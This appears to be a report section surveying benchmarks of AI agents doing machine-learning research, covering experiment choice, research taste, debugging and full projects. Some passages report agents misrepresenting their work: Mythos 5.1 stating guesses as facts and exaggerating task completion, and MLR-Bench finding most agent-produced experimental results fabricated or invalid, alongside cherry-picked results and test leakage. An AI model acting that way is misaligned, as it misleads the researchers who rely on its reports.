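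OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The best agent in the original study earned at least a bronze medal in about 17% of them. PaperBench (2025), also from OpenAI, is a harder version of the CORE-Bench exercise. Agents must reproduce 20 machine learning papers without the original code. The best agent at the time scored 21%, while a group of machine learning PhDs reached 41% on a subset of the papers after 48 hours of work. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies several times, so these scores don't measure what current agents can do.

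### The NanoGPT speedrun on a budget

In all of these tests, an agent with enough attempts may succeed by trial and error. In a lab, each attempt uses experiment compute, so it is more useful to measure how much an agent achieves with a fixed amount of compute. METR has a task that does this.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun with capped compute. The original is a public competition to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible. Under the cap, an agent that wastes runs on poor ideas or careless mistakes has fewer left for good ones. Its score therefore depends on planning and reading earlier results correctly, as well as writing code that works the first time. The cap also makes comparisons between models fairer, since none of them can win just by running more experiments.

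The speedrun has become an important part of METR's evidence on new models. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", primarily because of its strong performance on the budget version and information that Anthropic supplied. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit this summary before METR approved it.

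Prime Intellect, an AI company, has published more detailed results from a different version, in which agents try to reach the target in fewer training steps by improving the optimiser. The starting code needs 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 models made 153 runs without human help. The table gives the best run for five of these models, with progress measured as the share of the gap between the starting code and the human record that the run closed.

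| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Experiments | Days | Tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 811 | 8.7 | 1.1 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 292 | 2.9 | 0.7 million |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | not given | 3.6 | 2.2 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 427 | 3.0 | 2.3 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 963 | 6.1 | 2.2 million |

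More experiments did not reliably bring better results. Claude Opus 5 closed more of the gap with 292 experiments than GPT-5.6 Sol did with 963. If the difference comes from better choices, it is an example of the indirect effect of reasoning, in which better reasoning reduces the machine time needed. The comparison is loose because the models used different agent software and effort settings, and the best of several runs depends partly on luck. Winning entries to the competition are also public, so newer models may have learned some of their techniques in pretraining.

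The other doubt is that an improvement that works on a tiny model may help less on a large one, and only experiments much nearer the size of the best current models can show whether it does. But small-scale competitions do sometimes produce ideas that last. Muon, for example, became known through the NanoGPT Speedrun before it spread to large-scale training. An agent that does well at the speedrun can supply more such candidates, but a lab must still spend compute to test which ones work at full size.

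### Writing code and running experiments

Benchmarks usually give a single score for writing the code and running it. The two should be measured separately, because an agent can write a program in minutes but must wait as long as a person would for the training run to finish.

According to Prime Intellect's figures, Claude Fable 5 wrote 1.1 million tokens in 8.7 days. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, this would take about six hours, or 3% of the total time. The same calculation gives between 5% and 18% for the other four models in the table. These shares could be too low, because agents also need time to read results and some of the token counts may leave out hidden reasoning. Still, the agents probably spent most of their time waiting for experiments, even though the models they were training were tiny. By Amdahl's law, a version of Fable 5 that wrote instantly would have finished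 only about 3% sooner. To finish much sooner, it would have needed fewer experiments, shorter ones, or more chips to run them in parallel.

Agents can still save time by launching the next job as soon as a chip is free, including at night, and by noticing when something goes wrong. If a 23-hour run, like the longest of Xin's, crashes at two in the morning and nobody looks until ten, the lab loses eight hours, while an agent monitoring the run might restart it within minutes. Stopping a run that is clearly going to fail also saves compute, but monitoring doesn't shorten a run that goes well.

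Monitoring training runs seems to be one of the things AI agents now do best. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which succeed on 79% of checks on training runs and complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They fail 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, the software that runs finished models. A check on a run may be short and routine, while complex inference code is among the hardest software a lab writes, so these figures don't rule out the expectation that reasoning training helps coding most. Coding tasks vary widely in difficulty, and success on a benchmark of well-defined programming tasks doesn't extend to all of them.

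## Tests of choosing ideas and experiments

Choosing experiments takes a small part of a researcher's time, but it largely determines how much a lab learns from its compute. If one researcher needs ten runs to find an improvement and another needs five, the second finds twice as many improvements with the same compute.

Researchers use the term "research taste" for the skill of judging, before the results are in, which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Mahajan and colleagues, who posted an early test called *TastyBench* on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, divide it into strategic taste, which is choosing a good problem, and tactical taste, which is designing experiments to solve the problem and interpreting the results.

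If reinforcement learning mostly improves skills that a program can score quickly, reasoning models should have improved less at choosing ideas and experiments than at coding. Two tests published in 2026 seem to give conflicting evidence on this. The best model chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts in one test, but almost all models do about as well as guessing in the other.

### Holding the coding fixed

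In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured tactical taste on eight open-ended machine learning tasks, including choosing training data, pretraining small language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn them in training, but they published one they didn't use. In that task, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error across the languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher must decide how strictly to filter the common languages and how often to repeat the rare ones.

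The model under test plans experiments and interprets their results, but never writes or runs the code. It describes each experiment in words to a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the program, runs it on one H100 (a GPU common in data centres) and reports the results. The coding agent must not fill in missing decisions, suggest next steps or draw conclusions. Two AI monitors check the messages in each direction. During a run, the model under test can watch the figures, cancel the run or plan the next one.

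Every participant in TasteVal works with the same coding agent, so differences in score should come from choosing experiments and interpreting results. In tests like the NanoGPT Speedrun, an agent may do well because it writes better code or because it picks better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether working through a separate coding agent holds models back. Opus 4.8 was about as efficient when it wrote the code itself as when it directed the coding agent.

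Each run ends after 40 hours of GPU use, not counting thinking time, or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the topic. They then directed the same coding agent under the same limits, with no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results.

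### Measuring efficiency in GPU hours

Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with the best expert attempt on each task, using a ratio that they call the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = (GPU hours the expert needed to reach score s) / (GPU hours the model needed to reach score s)

Two runs rarely end at the same score, so s is the final score of the weaker run. The weaker run's time is its full 40-hour budget, and the stronger run's time is the number of hours it took to first reach s. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If it ends at a score the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall multiplier is the geometric mean over a model's runs on each task, then over the tasks.

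The ratio stops working when a model is much weaker or stronger than the experts. For example, a run that never reaches the expert's first score gets the same multiplier however bad it is. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare early models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5, then convert the results into expert units. To use invented numbers, if Opus 5 were 1.2 times as efficient as the experts, a model 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5 would get a multiplier of 1.8.

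A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean that half as many chips would be enough, because experiments run at the same time on a large cluster can't build on each other's results.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (best expert = 1) | Experiments proposed per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 | 24 |
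| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | | 1.00 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 | 37 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 | 23 |

Among released models in their standard setup, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above the human level. It refused one of the eight tasks, but its result hardly changes when the comparison uses only the other seven. The human baseline is demanding because it uses the best result from about three experts on each task, while a model's score is the average of all its runs.

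The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier can vary greatly from task to task, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure. Between 2023 and December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The fast rate remained after every change they made to the analysis, including leaving out the two newest models.

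Final scores show no such acceleration. Models' scores, measured as improvement over a deliberately simple baseline, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient as the experts, but its final score was only 14% higher. These two results are compatible if scores rise quickly and then level off, because a small lead near the end can then correspond to many hours of compute. For a lab, this means the newest models can match a known result much sooner, which is a smaller achievement than finding a much better one.

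The models also achieved their results without new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models chose as their final entries. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined published techniques and a few changed a technique's structure, but none had a component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, and about 72% of their solutions combined published techniques. The tasks therefore seem to reward knowing the literature and combining its techniques well.

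The best experts were still better than Fable 5.1 at allowing for random variation. They began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake a chance result for a real improvement.

### More thinking between experiments

TasteVal also includes one of the few tests of whether extra reasoning improves the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5 at several effort settings, and its compute multiplier rose from 0.58 at low effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum.

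They then tried a version that had to keep working after submitting an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On the six tasks in the effort comparison, this version was 1.38 times as efficient as ordinary maximum effort, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. The transcripts show that, while waiting for results, it often wrote down a numerical prediction, listed conditions for stopping a run early, and searched more of the literature.

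This is stronger evidence than the earlier experiment with an agent guided by a statistical model, where turning thinking off made almost no difference. That agent chose settings for narrow problems, whereas a researcher in TasteVal has to decide what to vary in the first place, which takes more reasoning.

The compute multiplier leaves out the inference compute used for extra thinking. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Forty GPU hours cost $100 at the paper's rate, so most of the $282 went on running the AI models rather than the experiments. If each experiment needed thousands of chips, the thinking would be a tiny share of the cost, and spending more on it would be easy to justify as long as it still improved the experiments.

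### Judging research proposals

The less favourable test concerns the choice between whole projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which of two research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The proposals are about AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Joren and Benton work at Anthropic, and Baig took part through the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. The program also supplied the seed material.

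The team had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have motivated 93 proposals that people had written for the fellowship. They filtered these questions, added some of their own, and had Opus 4.6 generate 135 new proposals from the resulting 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

Four researchers worked on each question. Each researcher first scored the three proposals alone and reported their confidence, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. To check the labels, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two in the other pair, who had not influenced them.

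Before discussion, researchers agreed with the other pair 53% of the time, close to chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among judgements a researcher held with strong confidence, but still no better than chance among the rest. Averaging the pair's original scores brought no improvement, so discussion did more than average out two people's errors. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort the recorded disagreements by cause. The largest group, at 23%, came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal.

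The final benchmark keeps only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. It also limits each proposal to ten pairs, since one had appeared in 40 pairs. Other researchers' scores agree with the label on an estimated 77% of the remaining 92 pairs. The estimate often combines scores from two different people, because nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible.

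Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%, Claude Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%. Each figure is uncertain by about 10 points because there were so few pairs. The ranking of the models therefore means little, but the gap between most of them and the human figure is fairly clear.

Some of the gap arises because models favoured the proposal that best answered the question shown, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question, far below chance. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points across five leading models.

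Models and researchers also valued different qualities in the proposals. Baig and colleagues had models rate the proposals separately for importance and novelty. The models' choices closely followed their own importance ratings, which hardly predicted what researchers preferred. Their novelty ratings predicted researchers' preferences moderately well, so the models could recognise a quality that researchers cared about, but these ratings had little to do with the models' own choices.

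Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum, a gain of about 11 pairs. It improved by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time, and no other model improved in both formats. Fable 5 may be the first model that can use extra reasoning to make better judgements of this kind, or the gain may be due to chance, because the set of pairs is small and the pairs are related.

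The human labels have weaknesses too. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four minutes to discuss it, much less than a lab would spend before committing months of work. Nobody carried out the projects, so the labels record which ones researchers expected to be good.

### Expert ratings and actual results

One explanation for the conflicting findings is that TasteVal scores results, while TASTE scores agreement with people, who may be wrong. Two older studies show how much opinions of an idea can change once someone tries it. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones but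 slightly less feasible.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 experts to carry out. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

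Those studies show that experts can overrate a proposal they have only read, so a model that disagrees with the TASTE labels could sometimes be right about which project would work. But the studies give little reason to assume that it is, because it was the AI ideas whose weaknesses appeared in practice. The models tested are now several generations old, so the results don't show how good today's AI ideas are.

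Baig and colleagues also report a small trial in a real selection meeting. In December 2025 they entered two AI proposals, picked from 40, in the first round of selection for the fellowship. They didn't tell the judges, and nobody noticed that an AI model had written the proposals. One came 37th of 74 and the other came last.

### Fast and slow feedback

Models don't always do well even when a test uses real outcomes, so expert opinion isn't the whole problem. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected records of AI agents working on software and machine learning tasks. They looked for points where an agent could go in two directions, one of which later turned out better. Some of these points came from two attempts at the same task that diverged, and others from a single attempt in which the agent gave up on one approach and succeeded with another. They hid everything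 after each point and asked 14 models to choose the better direction.

This gave 502 questions, 112 of them from machine learning research. To get a question right, a model had to choose correctly with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. Pan and colleagues then sorted the questions by how soon the deciding evidence appeared. The models averaged 62.3% on questions where a decisive fact was already visible, but only 21.0%, slightly below guessing, on those where it took substantial further work to see which direction was better.

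Extra reasoning made almost no difference. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, accuracy changed by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only two models compared. Both models wrote the most reasoning on the questions with the latest evidence, where they did worst. If the information needed to choose doesn't exist yet, thinking for longer can't supply it. The questions may make choosing look harder than it is, because many come from places where an agent had already gone wrong, and the filtering removed those that every judge model could answer from the wording alone.

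TasteVal is much more forgiving than TASTE, where anyone picking between two research proposals gets no result. A TasteVal run of 40 GPU hours with about 24 experiments allows less than two GPU hours for each, and scoring a solution usually takes under ten minutes, so a model that chooses badly gets a result soon and can choose again.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring rule and the validation data on four of their tasks, so models had to build their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could also see the scoring rule, so the figures understate how the models would compare with people who lacked the same information. Still, drops of about half are roughly what one would expect if models depend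 heavily on clear feedback.

Another result from TasteVal suggests that models are improving faster at learning from experiments than at predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the score of each of 1,173 experiments from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the limit set by random variation. But progress has been slow and steady since GPT-4 Turbo, and at the current rate models would not close 90% of the gap until late 2030. A lab can skip an experiment only if it can predict the result well enough, so slow progress on prediction limits how much machine time it can save.

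### Choosing the question

The two tests also cover different parts of taste. In TasteVal, the model had to solve a problem that Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen. TASTE tests judgment about which problem deserves months of work. A model might well be good at solving a given problem and poor at choosing one.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers found that the newest AI models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. This fits the pattern of strong tactical taste and weaker strategic taste. The result may not carry over to machine learning, because the paper covers political economy, where researchers study existing data more often than they train models.

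In machine learning, *TastyBench* tries to test the choice of research questions using the citation records of published papers. Mahajan and colleagues took 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, and ranked them by how quickly each gained citations. They then asked models to choose between pairs of papers from summaries that left out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly. However, citations also depend on the authors' fame and access to compute, the set included only papers successful enough to have at least 20 citations, and no people took the test.

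Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of proposals in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six current models the literature up to 2025 and compared the models' more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of the researchers' papers in both the work they cited and the ideas they put forward. This test is biased against novelty, because an excellent idea that nobody else had would count as a miss.

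None of these tests scores a choice between research questions by the results of pursuing both, so they can't fully separate weak strategic taste from slow feedback or unreliable labels. Slow feedback is the best-supported explanation, because Pan and colleagues used real outcomes throughout and still saw accuracy collapse as the deciding evidence came later. It would also explain much of the difference between choosing experiments and choosing questions, since a researcher may learn within hours whether an experiment was a good choice but can wait months or years to find out for a question.

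## Tests of interpreting results and judging research quality

Misinterpreting an experiment's result can waste all the work that produced it. The researcher may need to find out why a run failed, decide whether an apparent effect is real, choose the measure that matters, or give up on an approach that isn't working. Anthropic says its staff are still better than its models at choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends, the last two of which are part of analysis.

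### Finding why a run failed

Debugging a failed run is the part of analysis closest to coding, and models have become good at it. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag causing the crashes, then reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

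This method works well for crashes because after each change the job either crashes again or doesn't. Many failures in machine learning are less obvious. A training run can finish normally but produce a model that is slightly worse than it should be, which leaves no single event to reproduce.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes CoBench, an internal test the company built from many kinds of failures. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date, and has to find the root cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model compares its answer with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

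CoBench scores don't always rise with general capability. Mythos 5.1 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, though well within the margin of error, but it did slightly worse at finding root causes. Claude Mythos 5 had also done somewhat worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on an earlier version of the test. Anthropic suspects a quirk of the test, because its staff find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work.

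Results from everyday use look better. Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model grades the sessions, and a session passes if the agent clearly succeeded without needing correction. A session could still pass if the agent reached a wrong diagnosis and the user believed it.

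### Deciding whether an effect is real

Two identical training runs with different random starting points give slightly different results. Suppose that results vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of σ, and that a researcher runs each of two methods n times. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a real difference of size d to be twice its standard error, the researcher needs

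n = 8σ²/d²

runs of each method. A difference as large as σ takes 8 runs of each, and one half as large takes 32. Xin's largest runs took 23 hours, so 16 of them would occupy the chip for more than 15 days. No amount of thinking about a single pair of runs can replace the missing ones.

Searching through many ideas makes the problem worse. If an agent tries 24 changes that have no effect and runs each once, the best will on average score about two standard deviations above the mean. An agent that reports this result as a discovery is wrong, even though every number in its report is correct. Good reasoning helps here because a researcher who sees the risk can repeat the winning run before building on it, which takes little extra compute. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did this in TasteVal, the test of choosing experiments.

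Mythos Preview had similar trouble when METR tested it before its release in April 2026. According to a summary titled *METR*, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning task, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with those insights, implement them and test them. But the model judged ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

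Anthropic reports similar results from its own work, where it collected cases in which Mythos 5.1 fell short of a skilled researcher. In these cases, the model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much of a task it had finished, and left important claims unverified. These weaknesses were milder than in some earlier models. Anthropic gives no rate for them, and because it went looking for failures, the cases can't show how common failures are.

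*MLR-Bench*, a 2025 study by Chen, Xiong and colleagues, built 201 research tasks from workshops at machine learning conferences and examined what AI systems produced at each stage. The systems wrote coherent ideas and well-organised papers, but in about 80% of cases the coding agent's experimental results were fabricated or invalid. A well-written paper is therefore poor evidence that the experiment behind it was sound. The 80% includes results that didn't come from a real experiment as well as misreadings of good data. Several generations of models have come out since, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current agents go wrong.

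In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran controlled experiments on two open-source systems that carry out research from hypothesis to finished paper. They looked for four subtler faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of success, and picking the most favourable results after seeing them all. They found several of these, some more serious than others. Checkers caught the faults far more effectively when they had the code and logs of the whole process than when they had only the paper. A lab therefore can't rely on an agent's summary alone, and proper checking uses up some of the time the agent has saved.

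### Choosing the measure that matters

An experiment can be free of errors and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a new method might lower a model's average prediction error while making the model worse at the programming tasks its developers care about. The researcher has to decide which result to use to judge the method.

In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task and on METR's hardest software tasks. In the research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. On the software tasks, it did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. This is only one research task, but it suggests a weakness that benchmarks with automatic scoring would miss, because their measure of success is set in advance.

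METR (2026) later used another task of this kind, called Sunlight, in a short evaluation of Mythos 5.1 before its release. In Sunlight, an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report on it. The evaluation also included the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments with human ratings (Cooper et al., *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2026). Mythos 5.1 generally beat public models on all three. On the speedrun it was markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained it specifically for such tasks. It remained below expert level on Sunlight and the conceptual arguments, which needed the most judgment. An Anthropic researcher whom METR interviewed had the same impression.

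METR concluded that models do especially well when feedback is plentiful and success has a clear, continuous measure. It suspects that feedback in much of AI research is sparser and more expensive than in most tests, and that researchers must therefore predict results and devise their own ways to judge their progress.

For its November 2026 update, METR tested that last skill almost directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI systems and having its own researchers score the designs. Designing an evaluation means deciding what to measure, how to measure it, and how a model might score well without having the ability being tested. METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful, Newsroom America reports, citing MIT Technology Review. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from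 a year earlier.

These two findings are consistent if the bar is lower than what METR would need to use a design. In that case, models seem to have improved a lot within a year without producing anything the staff wanted. The staff are demanding judges because they design evaluations for a living, and many human proposals would probably fail to satisfy them too. Designs at this level would save a lab little time, because someone would still have to rework each one.

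In another of the November tasks, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Although philosophy is far from machine learning, the task isolates a skill that researchers use whenever they read a paper, judging whether an argument supports its conclusion when no experiment can settle the matter. Human judgments of this kind can also be unreliable, as the disagreements over research proposals in the study by Baig and colleagues showed. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

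Judging research quality also requires recognising what is new, and the evidence that models can do this is mixed. Their novelty ratings were moderately useful in that study of proposals. In a biology exercise, however, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). A model with this weakness could lead a lab to pursue many small changes that look like discoveries, though nobody has shown that the weakness is as strong in machine learning.

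### Anthropic's next-step test

Most investigations consist of many small decisions about what to look at next. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make these decisions, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as tracing the cause of repeated crashes or a low benchmark score. In each session, Anthropic found a point where the researcher took an unhelpful detour before getting back on track. It then showed various Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI or the researcher had proposed the better step.

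| Moments tested | Number | AI proposal judged better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher took a detour, best model of November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 129 | 51% |
| Researcher took a detour, best model of April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | 129 | 64% |
| Researcher's move was already strong, models in general | 127 | about 20% |

The rise from 51% to 64% is about 17 more moments. If the moments are independent, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so some of the rise could be luck. But every model was tested on the same moments, so comparing the models with each other is fairer than comparing them with people.

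Anthropic chose the moments in this test because the researcher had gone wrong, so even a mediocre adviser would often have proposed something better. The 64% therefore doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than a researcher. Anthropic says that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison between human and AI judgment.

The 127 strong moves show the effect of selection. Suppose a share w of a researcher's decisions are detours, the rest are strong moves, and the percentages for both groups apply to the same model. The model would then do better in a fraction 0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) of cases. This fraction exceeds one half only if more than 68% of the researcher's decisions are detours. If 10% were detours, the model would do better about 24% of the time. Many real decisions are neither detours nor especially strong, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a lab would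 do worse if it let the model make every decision.

The model could still be a valuable adviser if researchers could tell when to listen to it. That is hard because nobody knows at the time that they are starting a detour.

Anthropic added the strong moves to check whether the judge was biased. A judge biased towards text written by Claude would have favoured the AI there too, and this one mostly didn't. Hindsight bias is harder to rule out. At the detours, the judge had evidence that the researcher's direction had gone badly, but nobody had tried the AI's proposal, so any problems with it stayed hidden. This probably raises the AI's score at the detours and lowers it at the strong moves, where the judge compared a known success with an untested suggestion. The judge could also reward a lucky guess that matched what eventually worked.

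The test provides little evidence about whether models know when to stop. They gave their advice before the detour began, so they never had to notice that they were on one. The test also excluded sessions where the researcher never got back on track. The limited evidence available comes from Anthropic's staff, who saw Mythos 5.1 repeat actions that weren't working. Repeating a short command wastes little, but repeating a failed training run is expensive.

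### The cost of weak analysis

Errors in analysis can cancel the time saved in coding. In the hypothetical research cycle used earlier to illustrate Amdahl's law, making coding ten times faster cut the cycle from 100 hours to 68.5. Suppose a fraction q of the faster cycles end in a wrong conclusion, and someone always notices the error and repeats the whole cycle, with the same risk of another. Each sound result then takes 68.5/(1 − q) hours on average. That is about 76 hours if one cycle in ten is wrong, about 86 if one in five is, and the original 100 if just under one in three is.

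People make mistakes too, so the comparison with a flawless researcher is too strict. If researchers working without AI had to repeat a tenth of their cycles, agents could be wrong up to 38% of the time before the lab lost its advantage. Errors that nobody notices lower that limit, because colleagues may spend months building on a false result.

Faster coding saves staff time but no machine time, and each repeated cycle uses another 40 hours of runs. At an error rate of one in five, each sound result takes 50 hours of runs instead of 40. A lab with plenty of chips and few researchers might accept that, but a lab whose chips are always busy gets fewer sound results if agents make more mistakes than its staff did.

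It is still mostly unknown whether longer reasoning reduces these errors. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have scored below Opus 5 on CoBench because it ran somewhat shorter investigations with the same token budget, though Anthropic doesn't think this made a large difference. Results on related judgments are mixed. More effort improved Fable 5's choices between research proposals, but in the study by Pan and colleagues it hardly changed how well two OpenAI models chose between directions. A direct test would give one agent the same logs and results at several effort settings and count its false conclusions. Nobody seems to have published such a test for machine learning research.

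How much better reasoning helps probably depends on the kind of error. An agent that states an unchecked guess as fact could often correct itself with a little more work, if it spends that work checking the guess rather than defending it at greater length. If the effect is smaller than the variation between runs, the agent can work out that it needs more runs, but someone must still pay for them. A badly chosen measure is probably the hardest error to fix by thinking longer, because the agent may never question it. Anthropic saw this in biology, where Mythos 5.1 gave weak answers to weak questions because it extended whatever framing its users supplied.

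## Complete research projects carried out by AI agents

In a complete project, an agent builds each step on its own earlier work, so mistakes accumulate in a way they don't when a test of a single stage gives it a clean starting point. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step project without a mistake only about 60% of the time. If it also notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the figure rises to 78%. A complete project also shows which steps people still had to do.

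In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours on one GPU to train a small model. Rank and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model with 4 billion weights to write code. The agent started training on 203,000 examples, which would have taken almost 15 hours, as a brief trial would have shown. The training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, 38% complete. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run, and fixed a crash caused by a missing file. After one more round of training, the model solved 37% of the test problems, up from none in a first check. The planning mistake had used up more than half of the machine time, but a test of coding alone would not have revealed it because the code worked.

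### Supervising a stronger model with a weaker one

In April 2026, Anthropic published what it calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project end to end. Claude studied how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. AI safety researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with 0.5 billion weights as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The teacher labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the student learns from those labels. The floor is the teacher's own score on the task, and the ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. A method's result is the share of the gap it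 recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In a hypothetical case where the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

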